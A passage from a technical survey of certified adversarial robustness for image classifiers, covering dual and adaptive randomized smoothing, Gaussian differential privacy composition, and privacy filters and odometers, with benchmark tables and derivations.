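The ranking may depend on the classifier. Jeong and Shin used a different one and report that their fine-tuned system certifies 25.0% at radius 1.0, 16.2% at 1.5 and 8.8% at 2.0, more than either method certifies in Sun and colleagues' tests.

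With fine-tuning, the dual system certifies more images than the best single noise level only at radii of 1.5 and above. At radius 0.5 it certifies 45.3% of images, while $\sigma = 0.25$ certifies 57.0%. Without fine-tuning, it falls below the best single level at every radius. The single-level classifiers were not fine-tuned, so the dual system's lead at large radii may come as much from fine-tuning as from the choice of noise. A perfect estimator with a large enough $R_\sigma$ would do at least as well as every single level at every radius, because it would use the best level for each image. The shortfall comes from having to estimate the level and certify the estimate.

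On ImageNet, where the list contained only 0.5 and 1.0, the fine-tuned dual system is below the best single level at every radius:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Single level, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

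The dual system certifies 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% more images than Multiscale at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 respectively, but about a third fewer at radius 2.0.

Jeong and Shin object to comparing such systems with the best single level at each radius. They argue that the best levels together do not form one classifier, since nobody can know in advance which level to use for a test image. The objection holds for a system that must serve all radii at once. But someone who needs protection against attacks of one known size can pick the best level for that size and deploy a static classifier.

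Dual Randomized Smoothing is therefore useful in fewer cases than its average gains suggest. On CIFAR-10, a static classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ certifies more images than the fine-tuned dual system at every tested radius up to 1.25, but the static classifier cannot certify anything beyond about 1.6. Someone who needs some certificates at radius 2.0 could use a static classifier with $\sigma = 1.0$, which certifies 4.9% of images at that radius and labels 48.0% correctly without an attack. The dual system raises these figures to 6.7% and 70.5%. On ImageNet, switching from the static classifier with $\sigma = 1.0$ to the dual system raises accuracy without an attack from 56.0% to 74.0% but lowers certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 24.0% to 17.0%, and Multiscale beats the dual system on both measures.

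Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 22.58 seconds with the dual system, 14.07 with a single noise level and an average of 20.21 with Multiscale. The dual system takes the same time for every image, but Multiscale takes 14, 28 or 42 seconds, depending on how many noise levels it tries. An attacker could therefore slow Multiscale down by sending images that produce no majority at high noise.

### Which choices can be certified this way

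The theorem requires $\sigma(x)$ to be constant over a region, so the system must choose the noise level from a discrete set. If the rule varies continuously, like Súkeník and colleagues' rule based on distance to the nearest training images, almost any change to the input changes $\sigma(x)$, so $R_\sigma$ is zero nearly everywhere.

The list of noise levels also has to be short. When Sun and colleagues added 0.75 as a fourth level on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell at every radius they tested, for example from 41.3% to 35.0% at radius 0.5. They suggest that with four levels it is harder for the estimator both to identify the best one and to keep its choice stable. Adding levels therefore doesn't necessarily result in a more suitable one for each image.

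The same proof would cover a choice between several denoisers or a few settings of a purifier, but many input-adaptive defences make thousands of decisions for each image. For example, a mask might keep or remove each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. With 100,000 copies, dividing the failure probability among 3,072 certificates would lower the maximum radius only from about $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. But every decision would have to stay the same throughout the certified region, so a single pixel value close to the threshold would reduce the radius for the whole image to almost zero. Purified images and updated network weights usually vary continuously with the input, so there is no region in which they stay constant.

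## A noisy mask followed by a noisy prediction: certification by adaptive composition

Unlike Sun and colleagues' proof, Lyu and colleagues' Adaptive Randomized Smoothing can certify a mask that changes within the certified region. It computes the mask from a noised copy of the image, takes a second noised copy through the mask, and accounts for both copies in the certificate. The proof relies on theorems from differential privacy about repeated noisy measurements.

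### Privacy as a guessing problem

Differential privacy compares what a randomised procedure returns on two neighbouring inputs. In a database, neighbours differ in one person's record. For robustness, Lecuyer and colleagues call two inputs neighbours if they are at most a distance $r$ apart. A procedure $M$ is then $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

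$$\mathbb{P}(M(x)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}(M(x')\in S)+\delta.$$

Their certificate holds if the leading label's average score is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the runner-up's, plus $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$. This condition is stricter than necessary. If one label gets 90% of the votes under Gaussian noise and another gets the rest, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ certifies a radius of only about $1.05\sigma$, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives $1.28\sigma$.

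Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, replace the two numbers with a curve. Suppose someone sees one output of $M$ and has to guess whether the input was $x$ or $x'$. They can raise a false alarm, by guessing $x'$ when the input was $x$, or they can miss, by guessing $x$ when it was $x'$. Guessing $x'$ less often leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. The curve is a trade-off function $f$. $M$ is $f$-differentially private, or $f$-DP, if, for every pair of neighbours, nobody with a false-alarm rate of $a$ can achieve a miss rate below $f(a)$.

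Gaussian differential privacy, or $\mu$-GDP, is the case where the guess is at least as hard as telling a standard Gaussian from one whose mean is $\mu$ higher. Its trade-off function is

$$G_\mu(a)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu\big).$$

With $\mu = 1$, a guesser who allows 5% false alarms misses at least 74% of the time. With $\mu = 3$, both error rates can be as low as 7%. The definition does not require a database, and *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) states it for any notion of neighbours.

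Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, because anyone guessing from the original output could apply the same processing before they guess.

### The standard radius from one noisy copy

Adding Gaussian noise with level $\sigma$ to $x$ and to $x'$ produces two Gaussian distributions of the same width, with centres at most $r$ apart. Only the position along the line between the centres helps the guesser distinguish them. In units of $\sigma$, the guesser is comparing two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by at most $r/\sigma$, so the noisy copy is $\mu$-GDP with $\mu = r/\sigma$. The base classifier takes only the noisy copy as input, so its label has the same guarantee.

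The label can itself serve as a guess. Suppose label A gets a share $p$ of the votes at $x$, and someone guesses $x'$ whenever the label is not A. Their false-alarm rate is $1-p$, and their miss rate is A's share at $x'$. That share is therefore at least

$$G_{r/\sigma}(1-p)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big).$$

This is the same expression that Cohen and colleagues derived from the flat-boundary classifier, so it gives the standard radius exactly.

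A certificate can tolerate much weaker hiding than privacy can, because the noise only has to stop the attack from overturning a majority. Dong and colleagues consider $\mu = 0.5$ reasonably private and $\mu = 1$ borderline. But a label with 90% of the votes survives up to $\mu = 1.28$, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can be certified up to $\mu = 3.81$, where a guesser would be right about 97% of the time.

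### Adding up two noisy steps

Suppose a defence takes two noisy measurements. The first outputs $m_1$ and is $\mu_1$-GDP. The second computes a function of $x$ and $m_1$ and adds Gaussian noise to produce $m_2$. This second step must be $\mu_2$-GDP for every possible value of $m_1$. We want to know how well someone who sees both outputs can tell $x$ from $x'$.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best guess depends only on how much more probable the outputs are under $x$ than under $x'$. The logarithm of this ratio splits into a term for each step:

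$$\ln\frac{P_x(m_1,m_2)}{P_{x'}(m_1,m_2)}=\ln\frac{P_x(m_1)}{P_{x'}(m_1)}+\ln\frac{P_x(m_2\mid m_1)}{P_{x'}(m_2\mid m_1)}.$$

For two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are $\mu$ apart, the log-ratio is Gaussian. Its variance is $\mu^2$, and its mean is $\mu^2/2$ if the input was $x$ and $-\mu^2/2$ if it was $x'$.

Once $m_1$ is known, the second step is again a comparison between two Gaussians of equal width. Suppose first that their centres are exactly $\mu_2$ apart, in units of the noise, for every $m_1$. The second term then has the same distribution whatever $m_1$ was, so it is independent of the first term. The two variances add, and so do the two means. The total has exactly the distribution that a single comparison would have with

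$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}.$$

For some values of $m_1$ the centres may be closer together, for example because a mask hides the pixels that the attacker changed. We can then imagine giving the guesser an extra noisy clue that supplies exactly the missing separation, so that the total is still $\mu$. The guesser could always ignore the clue, so it can do no better without it. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

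Dong and colleagues prove a version of the composition theorem for arbitrary trade-off functions and show that it cannot be improved in general, because the later steps might ignore the earlier outputs. Combining arbitrary trade-off functions is awkward in practice, as *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) points out. With Gaussian noise, one number is enough to describe each step's trade-off function.

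Lyu and colleagues turn this result into a certificate. If step $i$ is $r/\sigma_i$-GDP for every L2 distance $r$, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with the effective noise level

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Here $p$ is the lower bound on the label's share of the votes, where each vote comes from a fresh run of all the steps. For instance, two steps with $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=0.707$ have an effective noise level of 0.5.

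A system that uses its earlier outputs to decide what to measure next gets the same radius, for the same $p$, as one that plans every measurement beforehand. This is because the noise level $\sigma$ above is exactly what a system gets by taking $k$ independent noisy copies of the same image and averaging them with the best weights, which favour the less noisy copies. The result holds when the designer fixes each step's budget $\mu_i$ in advance. If the budgets depend on earlier outputs, the proof needs a privacy filter.

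The theorem covers more than masks. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to training and testing together, with noise in both. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that extensions could help analyse defences that optimise at test time.

### What the second step may use

Every choice after the first step may depend on the input only through outputs that already contain noise. The second step may still use the raw image, but only in a computation of known sensitivity, and it must add noise to the result. In the masking design, the mask network takes only the first step's noisy output, $m_1$, as input. The system then multiplies the raw image by the mask, an operation of known sensitivity, and adds noise. The certificate would no longer hold if the designer fed the clean image to the mask network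 or adjusted the mask to the clean image's average brightness.

An attacker can still influence the mask, because noised copies of the attacked image produce somewhat different masks. The first step's budget accounts for this. The second half of the proof compares only runs with the same $m_1$, which have the same mask and the same amount of noise in the second step.

The method also avoids Súkeník and colleagues' limit on noise levels that differ between $x$ and $x+e$, because for any given $m_1$ the second step uses the same noise level for the original and the attacked image. That level may still vary between runs, falling to a third of its usual value on one and staying high on the next.

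The certificate applies to the vote over the whole pipeline, so every copy needs its own first noise, mask and second noise. Reusing one mask for all the copies would take much less computation, but the votes would then measure the label's share only for that mask, and the theorem requires the share over all the masks that the noise might produce.

### A second look with less noise

The theorem allows any number of steps, but Lyu and colleagues tested it on a network with two. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes that network as specially designed. The network targets L∞ attacks, for which the static certificate must divide its L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

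The network works in four stages:

1. Add noise with level $\sigma_1$ to the image, which gives $m_1$.
2. Feed $m_1$ to a small image-to-image network (a U-Net), which returns a mask $w$ with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add noise with level $\sigma_2\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, which gives $m_2$.
4. Average $m_1$ and $m_2$ pixel by pixel and classify the result.

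The noise in stage 3 can shrink with the mask because an L∞ attacker may change each pixel value by at most $r_\infty$. After masking, the change has an L2 length of at most $\|w\|_2\,r_\infty$. Dividing by the noise level gives a budget of $\mu_2 = r_\infty\sqrt{d}/\sigma_2$, which does not depend on the mask. The budget is therefore fixed in advance even though the amount of noise is not. The certified L∞ radius is

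$$r_\infty=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p),\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}}.$$

This is the static formula, including the factor $\sqrt{d}$, which earlier work showed is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. The mask can help only by raising $p$. It makes the important pixels clearer to the classifier, which then gives the right label more often.

Lyu and colleagues split the budget evenly between the two steps, with $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sqrt2\,\sigma$. For a 32 × 32 picture placed somewhere in a 96 × 96 background, an ideal mask keeps one ninth of the pixels, so $\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ is one third and the second noisy copy of the image has noise of $\sqrt2\,\sigma/3$, or about $0.47\sigma$. Averaging the two copies, with weights that keep each pixel's expected value unchanged and minimise its noise, lowers the noise on the kept pixels slightly further,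 to $0.45\sigma$. The discarded pixels appear only in the first copy, so their noise stays at $1.41\sigma$. Static smoothing would put noise of $\sigma$ on every pixel, so the mask reduces noise on the picture and increases it on the background.

| Image size | Share kept by an ideal mask | Noise in the second look | Noise on the picture after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 1.41σ | 1.00σ |
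| 48 × 48 | 4/9 | 0.94σ | 0.78σ |
| 64 × 64 | 1/4 | 0.71σ | 0.63σ |
| 96 × 96 | 1/9 | 0.47σ | 0.45σ |

An uneven split would also be valid. With $\sigma_1 = 2\sigma$, the second look's noise in the 96 × 96 case would fall to $0.38\sigma$, but the mask network would have to find the picture under noise of $2\sigma$. Lyu and colleagues also tried learning the split during training, but chose the even split because it performed reliably.

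These figures are for a fixed $\sigma$, which gives less L∞ protection as the image grows. To certify the same L∞ radius at 96 × 96 as at 32 × 32, $\sigma$ has to be three times as large. The picture then carries 3 times as much noise with static smoothing and 1.34 times as much with an ideal mask. The second factor stays below $\sqrt2$ however large the background gets, and $\sqrt2$ is the increase that comes from using half the budget on the first look. The noise in that first look still has to grow with the width of the image, so at some size the mask network will no longer be able to find the picture.

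This does not work against an L2 attacker, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. An L2 limit bounds the total length of the change, and the attacker can concentrate the whole change in the pixels that the mask keeps. The second look is then as sensitive as it would be without a mask, so it needs just as much noise.

### Results on images with added backgrounds

Lyu and colleagues built their main benchmark by placing each CIFAR-10 image at a random position along the edge of a larger, unrelated background photograph. They compared five methods: Cohen and colleagues' static smoothing, static smoothing with one learned mask for all images, the version of UniCR that tunes its noise only during training, Súkeník and colleagues' varying noise, and their own. The table gives percentage accuracy at radius 0 with $\sigma = 1$, averaged over three training runs.

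| Method | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static smoothing | 48.0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Static smoothing, fixed mask | 47.3 | 45.1 | 40.0 | 36.9 |
| UniCR | 46.1 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 41.3 |
| Súkeník and colleagues | 44.6 | 34.1 | 26.5 | 10.4 |
| Adaptive Randomized Smoothing | 49.3 | 47.6 | 50.4 | 56.3 |

At 96 × 96, the adaptive method labels 56.3% of images correctly and the best baseline 41.3%. The ideal mask would leave noise of 0.45 on the picture, close to the 0.5 at which plain static smoothing scores 63.6% on the small images by themselves. The learned mask therefore recovers most of the accuracy that static smoothing loses because of the background. Súkeník and colleagues' method scores 10.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Lyu and colleagues could not get it to train at this size and noise level, so its score is little evidence about the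 varying noise itself.

The test set has only 200 images, so each image counts for half a percentage point. A 15-point lead is large enough to trust, but many of the smaller leads are not. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and 64 × 64, the adaptive method scores 69.9% in the main results, 6.9 points above the best baseline, but 65.4% in the full results in the appendix, a lead of 1.4 points. At $\sigma = 1.5$ and 48 × 48, the fixed mask is slightly ahead of the adaptive method.

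The benchmark also suits the method almost perfectly. The background carries no information about the label, and the picture's position changes from image to image, so a fixed mask cannot follow it. Lyu and colleagues say they designed it to require adaptation. The results show that a network can learn to find the relevant region under heavy noise and that the theory is then useful in practice, but not how often real images have this structure.

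On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the object fills most of the frame, the gain is small. Over the full test set of 10,000 images, the adaptive method beats a tuned static classifier by between 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points, depending on the noise level:

| σ | Static, original training settings | Static, tuned settings | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 80.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| 0.25 | 73.7% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
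| 0.5 | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 46.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% |

At three of the four noise levels, retuning the static classifier helped more than twice as much as adding the mask, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the two gains were equal. The adaptive system also has an extra network, and no baseline has one of similar size. Comparing it with a static classifier that has a U-Net in front, trained to clean up the noisy copy, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from looking at the input a second time.

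### Faces and photographs

The CelebA experiment is a more natural case, in which the task is to decide whether the mouth in a photograph of a face is slightly open. The mouth takes up a small part of the image, and its position varies because Lyu and colleagues cropped each photograph at random to 160 × 160 pixels, keeping the mouth at least ten pixels from the edge. The learned masks concentrate on the area where the mouth is likely to be. The fixed mask cannot adjust to the mouth's position, and it kept at least 99% of every pixel.

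| σ | L∞ radius | Certified accuracy, static | Certified accuracy, adaptive | Accuracy at radius 0, static | Accuracy at radius 0, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 68.3% | 84.7% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.008 | 21.3% | 49.3% | 83.3% | 91.0% |

Certified accuracy improves far more than plain accuracy because the certified radius depends on how lopsided the vote is. With 76,800 pixel values and $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying a radius of 0.004 takes about 98.7% of the votes. Many images that static smoothing labels correctly fall short of this share, and clearer pixels around the mouth raise them above it. The paper does not give the number of test images, but every accuracy is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which is what three runs on 100 images would produce. Even with so few images, a rise from 45.0% to 79.3%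 is hard to attribute to chance.

The protection is still slight. An L∞ radius of 0.004 is about one brightness step, while the usual limit in attack experiments on CIFAR-10 is eight steps.

The gains nearly disappear on unmodified ImageNet photographs. At $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy at radius 0.001 rises from 48.9% to 50.5%, and accuracy at radius 0 from 57.2% to 57.4%. At $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy at radius 0.005 rises from 21.7% to 23.1%. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the fully trained system is slightly less accurate at radius 0 than static smoothing (65.7% against 66.5%). When Lyu and colleagues kept the static classifier and trained only the mask network, certified accuracy stayed close to the static result throughout. ImageNet objects often fill much of the frame, and their surroundings can help identify them, so there is less for a mask to remove.

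A better denoiser seems to matter much more than the mask on these photographs. Sun and colleagues' static classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, labels 74.4% of ImageNet images correctly. The comparison is rough because their classifier differs in other ways too, but the gap of 17 points is much larger than anything the mask adds. Lyu and colleagues list diffusion denoising among the improvements they have not yet combined with their method.

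The certified figures may understate the benefit. If the most frequent label counts as the answer even when it has less than half of the votes, accuracy on ImageNet rises from 60.7% to 64.2% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and from 47.9% to 53.8% at $\sigma = 1$. With a thousand classes, a correct label can have 40% of the votes, well ahead of every other label, and still get no certificate, because the usual procedure requires a majority. Bounding the runner-up separately might certify some of these cases.

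### The cost of looking twice

Certifying a 32 × 32 image took about 26 seconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 12 for static smoothing, because every noisy copy passes through the mask network as well as the classifier. Training also takes more computation. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, calls the overhead of even ordinary smoothing prohibitive. Doubling that overhead is easiest to justify for tasks like the one on CelebA, where a small region in an unpredictable place determines the label.

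*LipNeXt* also criticises smoothing because it can certify a fragile prediction by chance, and describes even a 0.1% rate of such failures as too high for some security-critical uses. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Lyu and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 5% per image. This inflates the radii only slightly. With their 50,000 copies, using the usual failure probability of 0.1% would lower the largest possible L2 radius from about $3.85\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$ for both the static and the adaptive method.

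## Privacy filters and odometers: choosing noise levels along the way

Lyu and colleagues fixed the budgets of both noisy steps before any image arrived. The second step's noise could depend on the mask, but its budget could not. A more flexible defence would use a first noisy look at the image to decide how much noise the second look needs. The composition theorem for fixed budgets does not cover such a defence, but results on fully adaptive composition do, as long as a rule keeps the total budget within a limit set in advance.

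### Why the budgets had to be fixed

A step that adds noise of level $\sigma_i$ to the whole image is $r/\sigma_i$-GDP against an L2 change of length $r$. The squares of these budgets add up, so we can drop the common factor $r^2$ and say that each step uses $1/\sigma_i^2$. Suppose the first step adds noise with $\sigma = 1$, and the system then picks a $\sigma$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for the second step based on the first noisy copy. The first step uses 1 and the second uses 16, 4 or 1, for a total of 17, 5 or 2.

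The fixed-budget theorem requires a single total, but this defence's total varies from run to run. Neither the average total nor the most common one can replace it. Suppose 98% of the runs on the original image pick $\sigma = 1$. The first look only partly hides an attack, so an attack of length 1 could raise the share of runs that pick a lower noise level from 2% to 15%. Those runs also hide the attack least. The totals on the original image therefore do not show what the totals would be on the attacked one.

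Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, studied the same problem for databases. In one of their examples, an analyst keeps asking questions and getting noisy answers until an answer exceeds a threshold. No guarantee fixed in advance covers the whole session, because it might go on indefinitely. If it stops after 100 questions, the analyst may want to apply a composition theorem as if that number had been fixed in advance, which is valid for some theorems but not others.

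The basic theorem for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy adds up the values of $\varepsilon$, so 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a total of 10. The advanced theorem gives about 5.8 but allows a failure probability of one in a million. Both theorems limit the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable a run's outputs are on one input than on its neighbour.

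When $\delta = 0$, each step always changes the privacy loss by at most $\varepsilon$, so the simple sum is valid whenever the analyst stops. The advanced theorem is tighter because increases and decreases in the loss partly cancel. But its bound holds only with high probability, and only for a number of steps fixed in advance. An adversary who knows both candidate databases can compute the loss after each step and stop when it is unusually high. Rogers and colleagues show that applying the advanced theorem once the analyst has stopped can therefore give an invalid bound.

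### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this setting, the privacy filter and the privacy odometer. A filter starts with a total budget for privacy loss. Before each step, it adds the privacy loss that step would allow to the total allowed so far, and it halts the session if the sum is too large. This guarantees that the whole session stays within the budget, except with a stated failure probability, however the analyst chooses the steps.

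A privacy odometer needs a failure probability but no total budget. After each step, it uses the budgets the analyst has spent so far to compute an upper bound on the privacy loss. The probability that any of these bounds is wrong is at most the failure probability.

If the budgets are fixed in advance, one composition theorem serves both purposes. With adaptive budgets, Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer must sometimes give a looser bound than a filter. For small budgets, a filter can limit the loss to the order of

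$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2\,\ln(1/\delta)},$$

which matches the advanced theorem. No odometer can in general do better than the order of

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2\,\ln(\ln n/\delta)},$$

where $n$ is the number of records in the database.

The proof uses the adversary who watches the loss and stops when it is high. At any one moment, the chance that the loss is far above its expected value may be only $\delta$. But a long session contains many moments far enough apart to give the adversary a nearly fresh chance at each. If the step number of each moment is a fixed multiple of the previous one's, a session of $n$ steps contains roughly $\ln n$ of them. An odometer's bounds must hold at all of these moments, so they have to be wider. A filter avoids this because its guarantee concerns only one limit.

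The extra factor is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$, and it is often negligible in privacy work. For a million records, ignoring constants, it is about 1.06 at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and about 1.37 at $\delta = 0.05$. Images have no records to count, but an odometer for images would face the same problem, with the range of total spending it has to handle in place of $n$.

### Filters without a penalty

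The first filters had the right order of growth but large constants. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) gave a filter that matches the advanced composition theorem for fixed budgets, including its constants. For steps of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the 2016 filter halts after about 150 steps and theirs after about 350. They measure progress by the sum of the squared budgets instead of the number of steps, which lets them apply recent bounds for random processes that hold simultaneously at all times. Their odometers are as tight as advanced composition at one preselected point, or within a doubly logarithmic factor of it at every point.

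Feldman and Zrnic had already built filters for Rényi differential privacy in 2021. Their proof tracks a power of the probability ratio between the two inputs, divided by a factor that grows with the privacy budget used so far. This quantity is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not increase on average whatever step the analyst chooses next, so choosing when to stop cannot increase it on average either. Feldman and Zrnic also made an odometer by starting a new filter whenever the previous one ran out. PixelDP's lead author, Mathias Lécuyer, instead ran several filters with different budgets at the same time (2021). Whitehouse and colleagues point out that neither odometer meets the original definition, which requires a bound that holds at all times with high probability.

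A Rényi filter can support a robustness certificate, but the radius is smaller than it needs to be. If a label has 90% of the votes and the filter's total budget is $1/\sigma^2$, the best Rényi order gives a radius of about $1.03\sigma$, while static smoothing gives $1.28\sigma$.

Gaussian differential privacy closes this gap. Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, and Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, independently proved the same theorem. If every step is $\mu_i$-GDP given the earlier outputs, and a filter ensures that $\sum_i\mu_i^2 \le \mu^2$ in every run, the whole interaction is $\mu$-GDP. The formula is the same as for fixed budgets, so choosing budgets adaptively does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

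Smith and Thakurta prove this by simulating all the answers in the session from a single Gaussian measurement with budget $\mu$, without any other access to the input. The session is therefore post-processing of that measurement and cannot reveal more about the input than the measurement does.

Suppose the total budget is 1. The single measurement is $W = b + Z$, where $b$ is 0 for one input and 1 for its neighbour, and $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. If the analyst first requests a step with budget 0.6, the simulator draws fresh standard Gaussian noise $V$ and answers $0.6W + 0.8V$. This has mean $0.6b$ and variance 1, as a real answer would. The analyst may then use the remaining budget, which is 0.8 because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The simulator answers $0.8W - 0.6V$, which has mean $0.8b$ and variance 1. The noise in the two answers is jointly Gaussian with covariance $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so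 it is independent. If the analyst requests a smaller second budget, the simulator adds more fresh noise. The first answer does not depend on the second request, so the analyst may use that answer to choose the request.

Koskela and colleagues use a supermartingale instead. After each step, they combine the privacy loss so far with the loss from a single Gaussian measurement that would use up the remaining budget. They show that no permitted next step can increase the resulting guarantee on average. In a private training experiment taken from Feldman and Zrnic, switching from the Rényi analysis to this one allowed 495 steps instead of 420 at the same $\varepsilon$.

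The Gaussian theorem cannot handle steps that occasionally fail completely and give the input away, as Whitehouse and colleagues note. Adding Gaussian noise to a quantity of known sensitivity never fails this way, but a defence might if its sensitivity bound were wrong for a few noise draws. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter allows for such failures by adding up their probabilities. Koskela and colleagues leave open how to get equally tight results for arbitrary noise distributions, which would matter for certificates that use other noise, such as Laplace noise against L1 attacks.

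### What a filter certifies

The translation to robustness takes one line. If each step is $r/\sigma_i$-GDP for every distance $r$ and a filter keeps

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\le\frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

then the squared budgets add up to at most $r^2/\sigma^2$. The whole run is therefore $r/\sigma$-GDP, and a label with a share $p$ of the votes gets the standard radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

For $\sigma = 0.5$, the total budget is 4. A first look at $\sigma = 1$ uses 1 and leaves 3. The system could use the rest on one look at $\sigma = 0.577$ or on three more looks at $\sigma = 1$, and it may choose between them based on the earlier noisy copies. It may also stop early, but this does not increase the radius, because the formula uses the total budget, not the amount used, so a sensible design would use whatever is left on a final look.

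The deployed system itself must enforce the limit for every possible run on every possible input. Checking that the 100,000 runs used for certification stayed within the limit is not enough, because an attacked image could lead to runs that exceed it.

For whole-image looks, choosing the noise levels along the way with a filter cannot certify anything that static smoothing with the same $\sigma$ and the right base classifier could not. Smith and Thakurta's construction generates the complete series of looks from a single noisy copy at level $\sigma$. A static classifier could run this simulation inside its base classifier and return every label with the same probability as the adaptive defence.

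A gain is still possible in two ways. The later steps can measure something other than the whole image, as the mask does against an L∞ attacker. A series of small steps may also be easier to build and train than the equivalent base classifier, even though both have the same information.

### The choice must come from noised outputs

Computing $\sigma$ from the raw input is unsafe even with a filter that keeps the total within the limit for every image. The original and the attacked image could still get different noise levels in the same step, so Súkeník and colleagues' strict limit on changes in $\sigma$ applies. Using the raw input to decide whether to take another look causes the same problem, because skipping a look is equivalent to adding infinite noise to it.

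The gradient ascent of Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues also depends on the raw input, so it is not post-processing, even though it runs the network only on noisy copies. To compute the gradient with respect to $\sigma$, it also uses the noise it drew, and subtracting that noise from the noisy copy recovers the raw image.

A version that discarded the noise and worked only from the noisy copies would be valid, but every copy would count against the budget. With one copy per step at $\sigma = 0.5$, 900 steps would use $900/0.5^2 = 3{,}600$, as much as a single copy at $\sigma = 0.017$. Even if 100,000 runs all voted the same way, the certified radius would then be only about 0.06.

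Measuring a single number uses much less of the budget. The average distance to the nearest training images, which Súkeník and colleagues used to set $\sigma$, changes by at most one unit when the image moves by one unit. A defence could add noise of level 2 to this distance, which uses only 0.25 of the budget, and then set $\sigma$ by any function of the noisy result, even one that jumps. If the second step uses $\sigma = 0.5$, and so 4 of the budget, the measurement reduces the radius by about 3% for the same share of votes. As with the noisy mask, the strict limit on changes in $\sigma$ does not apply here. However, the noise might make the distance too inaccurate to be useful for choosing $\sigma$.

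Individual filters do not directly give an L2 or L∞ radius, though they look like an exception to the rule. Feldman and Zrnic, and later Koskela and colleagues, track a separate privacy budget for each person in a database and compute that person's privacy loss from their actual data. Once someone's budget runs out, the algorithm stops using their record. The radius does not follow directly because the guarantee compares the database with a copy that lacks the record, while an attacker changes many pixel values slightly rather than deleting pixels.

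Software can help to enforce the rule. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library for private data analysis that marks every value computed from the raw data and tracks its sensitivity while the program runs. The programmer cannot view a marked value until the program has added suitable noise to it. The library then records the privacy loss in an odometer or checks it against a filter. It guards against honest mistakes but not against a programmer who tries to get around it. A similar tool for certified defences could catch a noise level or a mask that depends on the clean image.

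### Counting only the runs that spend little

In the example with two looks, a filter must allow the largest total, 17, because any run might use $\sigma = 0.25$. The effective noise level is then $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.243, and a label with 95% of the votes gets a radius of 0.40. The radius is the same even for an image on which 98% of the runs have a total of only 2.

Counting the votes differently gives such images a larger radius. The derivation and figures below do not come from a published paper, but they follow from the Gaussian filter theorem.

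Choose a limit $s$, and imagine a second system that works like the deployed one but stops without returning a label if the next step would take its spending above $s$. The stopping rule is a filter, so the imagined system is $r\sqrt{s}$-GDP at distance $r$. Let $p_s$ be the probability that a run on the original image spends at most $s$ and returns label A. On an attacked image at distance $r$, the imagined system returns A with probability at least

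$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_s)-r\sqrt{s}\big).$$

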